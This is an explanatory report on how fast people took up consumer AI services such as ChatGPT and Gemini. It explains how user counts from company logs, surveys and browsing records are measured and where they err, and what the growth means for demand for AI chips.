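# How fast people took up consumer AI services, and what this shows about computing demand and the spread of AI

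## Consumer AI services and the computing power behind them

A consumer AI service is a generative AI product that individuals use directly, either free or through a personal subscription. The most familiar are ChatGPT from the American company OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Claude from Anthropic. A person types a question or an instruction, and a model running in a distant data centre writes the answer. The same companies also sell their models to businesses, but statistics on consumer use usually exclude business use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts the Free, Plus and Pro plans but not the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. Its data therefore include work e-mails drafted on a personal account but not those drafted on an employer's account.

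OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, calling it a free research preview for collecting users' feedback (OpenAI, 2022). Some of the staff bet on how many users it would have after a week, according to a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million within five days. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

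Over the same years, the companies struggled to get enough of the specialised chips that run these services. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want to buy more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Unlike most software companies, AI companies can run short of physical equipment when their products become popular, because of how their services generate replies.

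### From a typed message to a reply

When a user sends a message (the "prompt"), software in the data centre first splits the text into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is about 1,000 tokens. The model is a mathematical function that takes in a string of tokens and calculates the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the function again. This builds the reply one token at a time until the model produces a marker that ends it.

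Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training comes first and sets the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. A company trains a given model once or in a few rounds, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

Each run through the function takes a great deal of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates the world's inference capacity, counts one multiplication and one addition per token for each weight the model activates, plus further operations that increase with the length of the text the model must take into account. Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone may download. Its trillion weights fill about 500 gigabytes even in a compact number format. No phone and hardly any home computer could hold that much in working memory, so the model runs in a data centre on AI chips,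 which are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, the standard example, cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven.

Chips must compute a chatbot's reply afresh each time someone asks for one, whereas a newspaper publishes an article online once and its servers send out copies, so each extra reader adds only a little data traffic. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and a co-founder of Epoch AI, discussed what this means for providers in a Scientific American interview, *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Heim said that a heavy user of Google's office software costs Google little more than a light one, but a person who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, which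 is why flat monthly subscriptions strain AI providers.

Serving many users on the same machine lowers the cost of each reply, but only up to a point. In a simplified calculation for short requests, Epoch AI found that the total output of a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6 rises with each additional simultaneous user up to about 870. Beyond that, more users only slow everyone down, and the provider needs another rack. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the pricing of inference, adds that nobody can store or resell a token. A provider therefore cannot use the quiet hours of the night to produce answers for the next afternoon. It needs enough chips for the busiest hour, or it has to make people wait.

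A chat reply is also the lightest kind of work these models do. An agent is a model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as searching, opening files, writing and running code, and using the results to decide what to do next. Each step requires another round of inference, and the input usually includes the record of earlier steps. Epoch AI represents general use by requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and agent use by requests with 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input and the same amount of output. Even the smallest of these inputs is far longer than anything most people type, because much of the input comes from earlier turns of the conversation, web pages the model has looked up, and standing instructions that the company sends with every query.

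### A unit for computing capacity

Chips in data centres differ widely in computing power, so their combined capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI data reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

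H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, but inference also depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Tracking H100-equivalents alone would have missed a good part of that year's growth in what the chips could serve.

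### Four factors

The computing power needed to serve users is the product of four quantities:

computing demand = users × requests per user × tokens per request × computation per token

This is an identity, so it is true by definition, just as a shop's takings equal the number of customers times the average bill. It is useful because a forecaster who uses it has to address each factor. The first factor is breadth of use, meaning how many people use a service at all. The second and third together make up depth of use, meaning how much each person does with it. The fourth depends on the model and how the provider runs it.

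Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If each message led to a request of Epoch AI's general type, with 9,000 tokens in all, the total would be around 160 trillion tokens a week, of which the model would write 18 trillion and read the rest. The message count comes from OpenAI's records, but the 9,000 figure is an assumption made for a different purpose. If the true average were 3,000, the total would fall by two-thirds with no change in the number of users. Public figures tend to be best for the number of users, worse for messages per user, and worse still for tokens per message.

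Heim estimates that if ten times as many people use AI, each ten times as heavily, the world will need close to a hundred times the computing power. This assumes that requests times tokens rise tenfold for each user and that computation per token stays the same. If providers cut computation per token to a tenth over the same period, the requirement would rise tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Providers do have ways to reduce computation. Heim describes ChatGPT's automatic mode, which chooses the model for each question, so a question about the weather need not go to the model that reasons longest. Models also differ widely in price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* lists prices per million tokens from $0.15 for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to $15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Prices include profit and are only a rough guide to computation, but profit alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold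 difference.

The factors also affect one another. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from short general requests, but only 500 million a second when each request carries 128,000 tokens of input. Most of this fortyfold drop occurs because the long requests contain about fourteen times as many tokens in total. The remaining factor of nearly three arises because each token takes more computation to process when the text around it is long. So a shift from chatting to agents raises both tokens per request and computation per token, and a forecaster who extrapolates the two separately will underestimate computing demand.

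Averages also hide large differences in how much people use these services. A newcomer who asks two questions a week and a programmer who keeps several agents busy all day each count as one weekly user. If the next hundred million users are mostly light users, computing demand will grow more slowly than the user count. Demand could also grow much faster than the user count, even with no new users, if existing users take up agents.

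Finally, the identity covers only the computing that serves users. AI companies also need chips to train new models and try out ideas, and Heim mentions recent reports that about 60 percent of the companies' computing went to research and development. Consumers share the remainder with business customers. A shortage that users notice may therefore come partly from how a company divides its chips, and a company may buy many chips without expecting a matching rise in use.

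### Capability, adoption and diffusion

Discussions of the spread of AI often conflate capability, adoption and diffusion, which can change independently. Capability is what the best models can do. Adoption means that people use them. Diffusion means that, after first use, the technology becomes part of people's work and habits and changes what they do.

The launch of ChatGPT shows that adoption can lag behind capability. OpenAI built it on a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the public rushed to use it. The company had since tuned the model for conversation, which changed its capability somewhat, but much of what people found so striking in December had existed for months without a free web page where anyone could try it.

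Adoption and diffusion are harder to distinguish, partly because the words overlap. Chatterji and colleagues write of the unprecedented speed of ChatGPT's "global diffusion", meaning the growth in users and messages. This usage is normal in the social sciences, where diffusion often covers the whole process by which an innovation spreads through a population. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes twice a week counts fully towards adoption, but the narrower sense of diffusion is needed to ask whether they have changed anything about how they live or work.

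OpenAI has defined its term "capability overhang" in two ways within one month. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes a gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes a gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. These gaps differ because someone can use a tool intensively and get little out of it. The main evidence concerns the first definition. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user, measured in the tokens the model uses to work out an answer. This finding shows how deeply people use the model but doesn't measure the value they get from it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the idea, because the same document promotes the company's programme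 of partnerships with governments as a way to close the gap.

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst quoted in Willison (2026), thinks talk of such a gap looks like a way for OpenAI to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit. Evans and OpenAI agree that most people use only a little of what the models can do, but they disagree about why, and the number of users is consistent with either explanation. If users simply have not learned what is possible, training and habit should deepen their use, and both computing demand and the spread of AI will follow the user count after a delay. If the product does not yet give most people a reason to do more, a billion users could stay light users until somebody builds a better one.

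Two inferences from adoption figures, one about computing demand and one about the diffusion of AI, are therefore worth testing. The first is that because the number of users has grown so fast, the need for chips will grow at a similar pace. This relies on the first of the four factors and on untested assumptions about the other three. The second is that because more than a billion people use these services, AI must be changing work and the economy about as quickly as it gained users. The evidence for this is a count of accounts that were active at least once in a week or a month, which doesn't measure what their owners now do differently.

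## How users are counted, and what each count leaves out

Estimates of how many people use AI come from companies' own logs, surveys, and software that records what people do online, and they often disagree. In surveys taken in 2026, the share of American adults who use AI ranged from 49 to 65 percent. Growth during the year accounts for some of that range, but the surveys also cover different groups and periods, and they define use differently.

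### Company counts

A company measures its active users by counting the distinct accounts or devices in its logs over a set period, which is seven days for weekly active users and about thirty for monthly active users. If 60 million people use a service every week and another 40 million use it one week in four, the company can correctly report either 70 million weekly users or 100 million monthly users.

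The gap between weekly and monthly counts depends on how many people use the service only occasionally, and AI services seem to have many such users. In a March 2026 survey of American adults by the polling company Ipsos (2026), 34 percent of those who had used an AI service in the past week had done so on just one day. Many of them probably skip some weeks, so they drop in and out of the weekly count but stay in the monthly one.

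Counting accounts or logged-out visitors also overstates the number of people. Chatterji and colleagues note that ChatGPT has more accounts than users, since one person can hold several. Visitors who do not log in are harder to count, because a website recognises them only by a cookie, a small file it stores in the browser. Someone who opens a chatbot on a phone and a laptop without logging in looks like two visitors, and if they clear the cookies on one device, they look like a third on their next visit.

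Other errors lower the count. A family that shares one account counts as one user, and a company may leave out whole groups. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a public dataset on ChatGPT use, and the data of Chatterji and colleagues both omit accounts that organisations manage. Duplicates probably raise most company totals more than shared accounts lower them, but an outsider cannot tell by how much.

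A constant percentage error in user counts has little effect on measured growth. If accounts outnumber people by a tenth every year, the growth rate is still correct. A change of definition distorts growth figures more, for example when a company starts counting visitors without accounts and its total jumps overnight.

### AI that people did not go looking for

Embedded AI is AI built into a product that people open for some other reason, such as a search engine, a messaging app or a word processor. Google puts AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above many of its search results, so someone checking a bus timetable may read one without intending to use AI. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reports Pew Research Center survey figures showing that 60 percent of US adults read AI Overviews, while 49 percent use chatbots.

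Ipsos asked people how they had used individual AI services and let them give more than one answer. Of the 264 Gemini users asked, 39 percent had typed into a chat on the Gemini site or app, 47 percent had seen an AI summary at the top of a Google search, and 32 percent had used Gemini inside another Google product such as Gmail. Among Microsoft Copilot users, 42 percent had typed into its own chat and 61 percent had used it inside programs like Word or Excel.

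In the same survey, 21 percent of adults said they had used Gemini in the past week. If 39 percent of those opened the chat, only about 8 percent of adults used Gemini in the way most people use ChatGPT. Both figures are valid, but the first includes use embedded in other products and the second counts only chat. Embedded use can be deliberate, though. Fifty-five percent of Meta AI's users had reached it through WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, and some of them surely opened a conversation with it on purpose.

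People often compare ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users with Gemini's 1 billion monthly users. The difference in period does not prevent a ranking by itself. Anyone active in a given week is also active in the month around it, so ChatGPT must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users and probably a good many more. If OpenAI and Google counted in the same way, ChatGPT would be ahead, by an unknown margin. (With the periods swapped, so that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion monthly users and Gemini 1 billion weekly ones, even identical counting would not settle the order.)

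OpenAI and Google may not count users in the same way. Which service ranks higher depends on how many duplicate accounts and logged-out devices each total includes, and above all on what Google counts as using Gemini. A total that included everyone who sees AI text in Google Search could be far larger than one limited to the Gemini app. Asking the same people about both services gives a cleaner comparison. Ipsos did this and found that 31 percent of American adults used ChatGPT in a given week and 21 percent used Gemini, including embedded use, though the result applies only to the United States.

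### What surveys measure

A survey counts people, so someone with three accounts counts once, and it can cover every service. But it relies on respondents remembering what they did and recognising it as AI. Someone who reads a search summary without noticing that AI wrote it will not report it.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, mostly online with some by telephone (*About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). Fifty-one percent said they did not use AI chatbots, and 24 percent said they used them at least about once a day. Two weeks later Ipsos, working for Epoch AI, asked 2,021 adults which of a list of AI services they had used in the past week. Half had used at least one, 49 percent had used none and 1 percent skipped the question.

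The two surveys agree closely on how many people use AI but differ widely on how often. Epoch AI's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that 8 percent of adults used AI on at least six days a week in March, a third of Pew's daily figure. The most likely reason is that the questions differed. Pew asked people to describe their habits, whereas Ipsos asked on how many days they had used AI in one particular week, and a person who thinks of themselves as a daily user may well have skipped two days that week. For forecasters, this is a bigger problem than a disagreement of a few points about how many people use AI, because computing demand also depends on how much each person uses it.

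### A fall in use that probably did not happen

*Polling on AI usage* (2025) describes an earlier Epoch AI poll, for which the polling firm Blue Rose Research questioned 5,660 adults online between 25 November and 3 December 2025. According to the news site Aigazine, about 45 percent had used no AI service in the previous seven days, so about 55 percent had. In the March poll, 50 percent had. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that one American adult in twenty gave up AI over the winter.

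Could this be chance? The standard error of a percentage from a simple random sample is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of respondents. For March, p is 0.5 and n is 2,021, so the standard error is 0.0111, or 1.11 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.2 points, which is the margin Ipsos publishes, and a 95 percent confidence interval from 47.8 to 52.2 percent. If Ipsos repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated like this would contain the true share. (Epoch AI's charts show 90 percent intervals, for which the multiplier is 1.645 and the margin 1.8 points, so the same poll can appear with two different margins.)

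The same calculation for the first poll gives 55 percent plus or minus 1.3 points. The two intervals do not overlap, and the gap between the polls is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. But the formula only accounts for chance in who is sampled from the population a method can reach, not for any difference between the populations that two methods reach.

The Blue Rose and Ipsos polls differed in how they recruited respondents and in whom they represented. An online survey tends to reach people who spend a lot of time online, and they are more likely to use AI. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that Ipsos used a probability panel for the March poll, which draws home addresses at random and invites the people who live there, so respondents cannot simply volunteer. Blue Rose adjusted its results to represent registered voters, while Ipsos adjusted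 its own to represent all adults.

Pollsters make such adjustments by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. In the first poll, 3,382 of the 5,660 respondents, or 60 percent, reported using AI, and weighting lowered the figure to about 55 percent. In March, 1,032 of 2,021 did, or 51 percent, and weighting lowered the figure to 50 percent. Weighting can correct for having too few 70-year-olds, but the 70-year-olds who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than others their age, and weighting by age can't correct for that.

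The questions also differed, though probably not enough to matter much. The questionnaire written for the first poll, *Epoch AI's Polling the Public on AI Usage*, asks about "the past 7 days" and includes Replika, a companion chatbot that was not on the March list.

Surveys that kept their methods constant found use rising. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organisation at the University of Chicago, shows that the share of adults who never use AI fell from 51 to 38 percent during 2025. Edison Research at SSRS (2026), which studies audiences, found that weekly use rose from 52 percent in February 2026 to 65 percent in May. Neither series covers exactly the months between Epoch AI's two polls, but together they make a real drop in use over that period hard to believe. The five-point drop between the polls most likely comes from the change of method.

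### Later polls and other surveys

Comparisons between Epoch AI's later polls have the same problem, because the July 2026 poll covered only employed people. Ipsos (2026) screened 1,747 adults for employment and kept 1,103, giving a margin of error of 3.0 points. Employed people use AI more than others, so comparing the March and July results would show an increase even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

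The October poll again surveyed all adults, with 2,015 respondents between 9 and 11 October, and it is the first in a monthly series with fixed core questions. According to the October edition of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the wording changed from "past week" to "past 7 days", which stops people from thinking of the last calendar week. The top answer to the question about days of use is now "5 or more days", which groups people who used AI on five days with those who used it on six or seven. The results therefore can't be compared with Edelman's earlier figures for near-daily use, which were 8 percent in March and 19 percent in August, so October is best treated as a new starting point.

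Other pollsters' results show how much method can shift the total. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey from May in which 65 percent of adults had used a language model in the past week, the same as Edison's figure for that month. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* has a lower figure, 60.8 percent, even though it covers only people aged 18 to 64, leaving out the older adults who use AI least, does not require use in the past week, and dates from August, three months later. All three should make the Harvard figure higher, so differences between pollsters must be worth at least several points.

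A report can switch between counting people and counting households without readers noticing. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) opens with the statement that 57 percent of Americans have used AI tools, based on a Census Bureau survey from June 2025. Further down, the article explains that respondents reported whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. If each of two adults in a home had a 35 percent chance of using AI, independently of the other, 58 percent of such homes would contain a user. Partners' habits tend to be alike, which narrows the gap, but the household figure will still be higher than the individual one.

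Weighting also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which Epoch AI calculates by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. If three respondents have a weight of 1 and a fourth has a weight of 3, the effective sample size is 36/12, so the four provide only as much information as three equally weighted people. Pew interviewed 5,119 people, but its margin of error of 1.6 points is what a simple random sample of about 3,750 would give.

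For small services, the uncertainty in a poll estimate is large compared with the estimate itself. Epoch AI (2026) estimated weekly use of Claude at 3.0, 4.4 and 4.3 percent of adults in three polls in March and April 2026. The 90 percent interval ran from 2.4 to 3.6 percent for the first poll and from 3.4 to 5.4 percent for the last. Epoch AI found a statistically significant upward trend only for Claude, with a p-value of 0.0448 on a one-sided test for growth. This is fairly weak evidence, because if nine services were not growing at all and the tests were independent, there would be a 37 percent chance of at least one passing the usual 5 percent threshold. Claude may well have been growing that spring, but these three polls alone do not establish it.

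Careless answers also distort small percentages. If one respondent in a hundred ticks boxes at random, the estimate for a service used by 1 percent of adults could be badly off, even though the estimate for ChatGPT barely changes. Epoch AI's October list therefore included an invented service, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to have used it.

### Browsing and message records

A third approach is to record what people do on their own computers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses data from Comscore, which measures website audiences. Households let Comscore install tracking software on a home computer in exchange for free programs or similar rewards. The data cover more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024 and include the address, time and length in seconds of each website visit. Comscore filters out bots and visits of less than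 three seconds.

For their main sample, Blank and colleagues kept households that browsed in at least six months of 2021 and were still in the data after ChatGPT came out. This let them compare the same household before and after it started using ChatGPT, which a single survey cannot do. The browsing records also do not depend on people's memory or willingness to admit to using AI. But they do not show what anyone typed, so the researchers inferred the purpose of a ChatGPT session from the other sites the household visited within 30 minutes of it.

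The sample over-represents households headed by someone aged 45 to 54, which make up 39 percent of it but only 18 percent of American households with internet access. It under-represents those headed by someone 65 or over. Blank and colleagues weighted the households to match the census on age and income. As with the first Epoch AI poll, weighting cannot correct for any other ways in which people who share their browsing history in exchange for free software differ from everyone else.

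One measure of adoption is the share of households that had ever visited ChatGPT, which rose from 9.3 percent at the end of 2023 to 16.3 percent at the end of 2024. This measure does not show how many households were still using it, because one that tried ChatGPT once and never returned still counts. A second measure is ChatGPT's share of all browsing time, which rose from 0.14 to 0.40 percent over the same year, proportionally faster than the share of households that had tried it.

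The adoption levels in the browsing data are too low, because the data leave out phones and Blank and colleagues removed computers that belonged to employers. They cite a survey by Bick and colleagues from the second half of 2024 in which 18 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past week. The browsing data show a smaller share of households ever using it, even though a household often has several members who might have tried it. Blank and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound and find it reassuring that surveys show similar growth. The growth rate is more useful than the level, but it is also too low if people were moving from the website to the phone app in those years.

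Records of messages have a different bias, in that they overrepresent heavy users. If one person sends 90 messages and ten others send one each, that one person accounts for nine-tenths of the messages. OpenAI's Signals dataset rests on a sample of messages, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a tool for exploring ChatGPT use that Epoch AI built on metadata from 8.3 million messages. Such records are well suited to studying the load on a company's chips, but they give a poor picture of the typical user unless researchers first group the messages by account.

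| Question | Most suitable measure | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| How many people in a country use AI? | Survey of a random sample | Depends on memory; people overlook embedded AI |
| How fast is one service growing worldwide? | The company's weekly count, with a constant definition | Accounts exceed people; definitions can change |
| Which of two services has more users? | One survey that asks about both | Large relative error for small services |
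| How many people does AI in search reach? | Survey question about AI summaries | Too low if people do not notice them |
| How much work do users send to a service? | Message records | Often leave out employers' accounts |
| What do households do differently after adopting AI? | Browsing records | Miss phones and work computers |

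## How fast the number of users grew

ChatGPT has the longest and best-documented growth record of any consumer AI service. The figures come from OpenAI, which counts accounts and devices rather than people.

### ChatGPT from launch to 1.2 billion

| Date | ChatGPT users | Added per month since the previous date | Growth as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | over 1 million registered | – | – |
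| November 2023 | over 100 million weekly | about 8 million | not comparable |
| November 2024 | almost 350 million weekly | 21 million | 3.5-fold |
| End of July 2025 | over 700 million weekly | 44 million | 2.8-fold |
| 27 February 2026 | about 900 million weekly | 29 million | 1.5-fold |
| Mid-August 2026 | 1 billion weekly | 18 million | 1.3-fold |
| 2 November 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly | 77 million | 2.3-fold |

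The figures up to July 2025 come from Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI announced the February 2026 figure, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). The date when ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users is less certain. BNN Bloomberg reported on 31 July that OpenAI had more than a billion active users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts the weekly milestone between 6 August and mid-August.

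The last column converts each period's growth to a yearly rate, so that periods of different lengths can be compared:

annual growth = (users at the end ÷ users at the start)^(365 ÷ days between)

The number of users rose from 700 million to 900 million in the 211 days from the end of July 2025 to 27 February 2026. That is 1.29-fold growth, which at that rate would be 1.54-fold over a full year.

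ChatGPT's percentage growth has fallen since its second year, but the number of users it adds each year has risen. In its second year it grew 3.5-fold and gained about 250 million weekly users. Between July 2025 and November 2026 it grew only about 1.5-fold a year, but it gained users at a rate of 400 million a year because it was growing from a much larger base. Extending the 3.5-fold rate from November 2024 would have produced a forecast of more than 4 billion weekly users by November 2026.

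The 2.8-fold rate for the first half of 2025 is the least reliable in the table. Chatterji and colleagues count only logged-in users for the earlier dates but all users, including visitors without an account, for July 2025. If a tenth of the July total had not logged in, the annual rate for logged-in users would be 2.4-fold. The starting point is also uncertain. Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts* gives 300 million weekly users for December 2024, which would raise the rate to about 3.6-fold. Growth was fast by any of these figures, but they are too uncertain for the difference between 2.8 and 3.5 to mean much.

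Growth then slowed in the winter of 2025–26. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If that date is right, ChatGPT took two to three months to grow from 700 to 800 million and four to five months to grow from 800 to 900 million. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* cites the news site The Information, which attributed the slowdown to a user backlash against the GPT-5 model and stronger competition. ChatGPT reached a billion seven months later than OpenAI had projected.

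### The jump in late summer 2026

The figure of 1.2 billion is usually traced to Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as telling Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology that ChatGPT had gone from "one billion to 1.2 in just the last two months", a gain of roughly 100 million users every 30 days. If the number of users kept growing by 20% every two months, it would roughly triple in a year. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates the interview to 2 November, at an OpenAI event in New York.

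But OpenAI was already using the same number five weeks earlier. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a summary of its developer conference on 29 September, tells developers that they can reach 1.2 billion users. If both statements are right, OpenAI gained the 200 million users within six to eight weeks of reaching a billion, and the rounded total did not change in October. The table's average of 77 million a month therefore probably combines a period of very fast growth with a slower one.

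No smooth curve fitted to the earlier data would have predicted this. If ChatGPT had kept growing at its February to August 2026 pace, it would have had about 1.05 billion weekly users at the start of November.

The cause of the jump is unclear. OpenAI presented its GPT-6 Astra model at the same conference where it cited the 1.2 billion figure, so the model probably came too late to explain the jump. The start of the school year is a more likely cause, because Chatterji and colleagues found that adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, and many people that age are students. ChatGPT also grew faster between July and October 2025 than in the months that followed. But two years are weak evidence for a seasonal pattern, and OpenAI changes its products often.

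A change in counting could also explain part of the jump. The News in Data quotes OpenAI's phrase "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which might mean that it added several products together. The agent products are too small to explain much of the increase. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) gives ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a combined total of a little over 35 million weekly users, most of whom probably also use ordinary ChatGPT. The inclusion of visitors without accounts is harder to rule out as a cause. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI has not made clear when it began including them in its public figures. It also notes that OpenAI has since quoted the 1.2 billion to advertisers, which gives the company a reason to prefer a broad count.

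### The other services

| Service | Latest total | Date | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly | November 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion monthly | October 2026 | Google |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly | May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude | about 245 million monthly | May 2026 | Sensor Tower (estimate) |
| Grok | 117 million monthly | March 2026 | SpaceX |

Google reported 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app in October 2025, 750 million by February 2026, more than 950 million in July and 1 billion on 11 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, calculates that the number of users rose 54 percent over the year to October, almost the same as ChatGPT's recent average. The latest quarterly increase was only about 5 percent,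 or 22 percent at an annual rate, but this is a minimum because Google gave its October total only as "1B+".

The News in Data reports that Sensor Tower, an independent company that estimates the use of every app by the same method, put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. Google has not explained how it defines a monthly active user. SiliconANGLE notes that Gemini has been replacing Google Assistant on Android phones, so many of its users got it by default rather than by choosing to download it. Sensor Tower's estimate of 1.1 billion monthly ChatGPT users in the same month fits much better with OpenAI's own reports of 900 million weekly users in February and a billion in August.

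Anthropic publishes no user totals for Claude, but the web-analytics company Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, a 17-fold increase. Gemini grew only about 1.5-fold in a year but added more than twice as many users.

The only user total for Meta AI dates from May 2025, when Meta last updated it. The number for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, comes from SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing. The filing does not explain how SpaceX counts people who use Grok inside the social network X.

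Adding these totals together would double-count the many people who use more than one service. The totals also leave out Chinese services such as DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so most of these services' users there would add to the overall number.

Consumer AI as a whole probably grew faster than ChatGPT, whose weekly users more than doubled in roughly the year to January 2026. Over that year, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent, according to data from the app-tracking company Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). Rijo reports a similar shift in Comscore's data for the United States, where ChatGPT's share of the prompts sent to seven assistants fell from 70 to 50 percent in the first half of 2026. Comscore did not publish the size of its panel or a margin of error.

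### Comparison with earlier technologies

News reports often compare ChatGPT with social media by counting the months each service took to reach a billion users. The News in Data's figures, arranged by launch date, are as follows:

| Service | Launch | Months to a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | February 2004 | 103 |
| Instagram | October 2010 | 92 |
| TikTok (outside China) | September 2017 | 49 |
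| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 44 |
| Gemini | March 2023 | 41 |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | 20 |

The comparison understates ChatGPT's growth, because OpenAI counted weekly users and the other companies mostly counted monthly ones. Even so, ChatGPT reached the mark only five months faster than TikTok, and for about the first two and a half years after launch, TikTok had more users than ChatGPT did at the same age.

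The table also shows a problem with this kind of race: every service reached a billion faster than the one launched before it. A service launched in 2004 had to wait for much of the world to get online and then to buy smartphones, whereas one launched in 2022 could reach billions of people at once. Suppose two services each win over 5 percent of everyone online every year. With 2 billion people online, that comes to 100 million new users a year, and with 5 billion it comes to 250 million. The later service looks two and a half times as fast, though people find it no more attractive. (The table is also a selection of winners. Twitter never reached a billion, and Grok and Claude have not done so yet.)

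These times also depend on which launch date is used. BNN Bloomberg says that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, not the eight and a half in the table. The difference is roughly the time between Facebook's start as a site for Harvard students and its opening to the general public in 2006. TikTok's time is counted from the launch of the international app, leaving out the earlier Chinese version, Douyin, but its total includes the users of Musical.ly, an app that merged into it in 2018.

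Comparisons with the personal computer and the internet rest on different evidence. Chatterji and colleagues call the speed of ChatGPT's adoption unprecedented, citing the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the two older technologies. But Bick and colleagues used American data, which support a claim about the United States better than one about the world.

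Adopting a chatbot also takes less money and effort than adopting a computer or the internet did. A household that wanted a computer in the 1980s had to spend a large sum on it, and one that wanted the internet in the 1990s usually needed a computer and a telephone line first. Someone who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 already had the equipment and could get started in five minutes. A first visit to a chatbot is therefore much weaker evidence that someone expects to get a lot out of it than buying a computer was. Paying for a chatbot would be a closer equivalent to buying a computer, and about one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users had a subscription in February 2026. Generative AI may still have spread faster than the computer by that kind of measure, but the headline comparison does not establish this.

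### Why it went so fast

Most explanations for this speed concern how cheap and easy it is to start. ChatGPT is free to try, runs in a web browser on devices people already own, and has not required an account since April 2024. These advantages explain much of why chatbots spread faster than computers did. They explain less of the difference from social media, because Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were also free.

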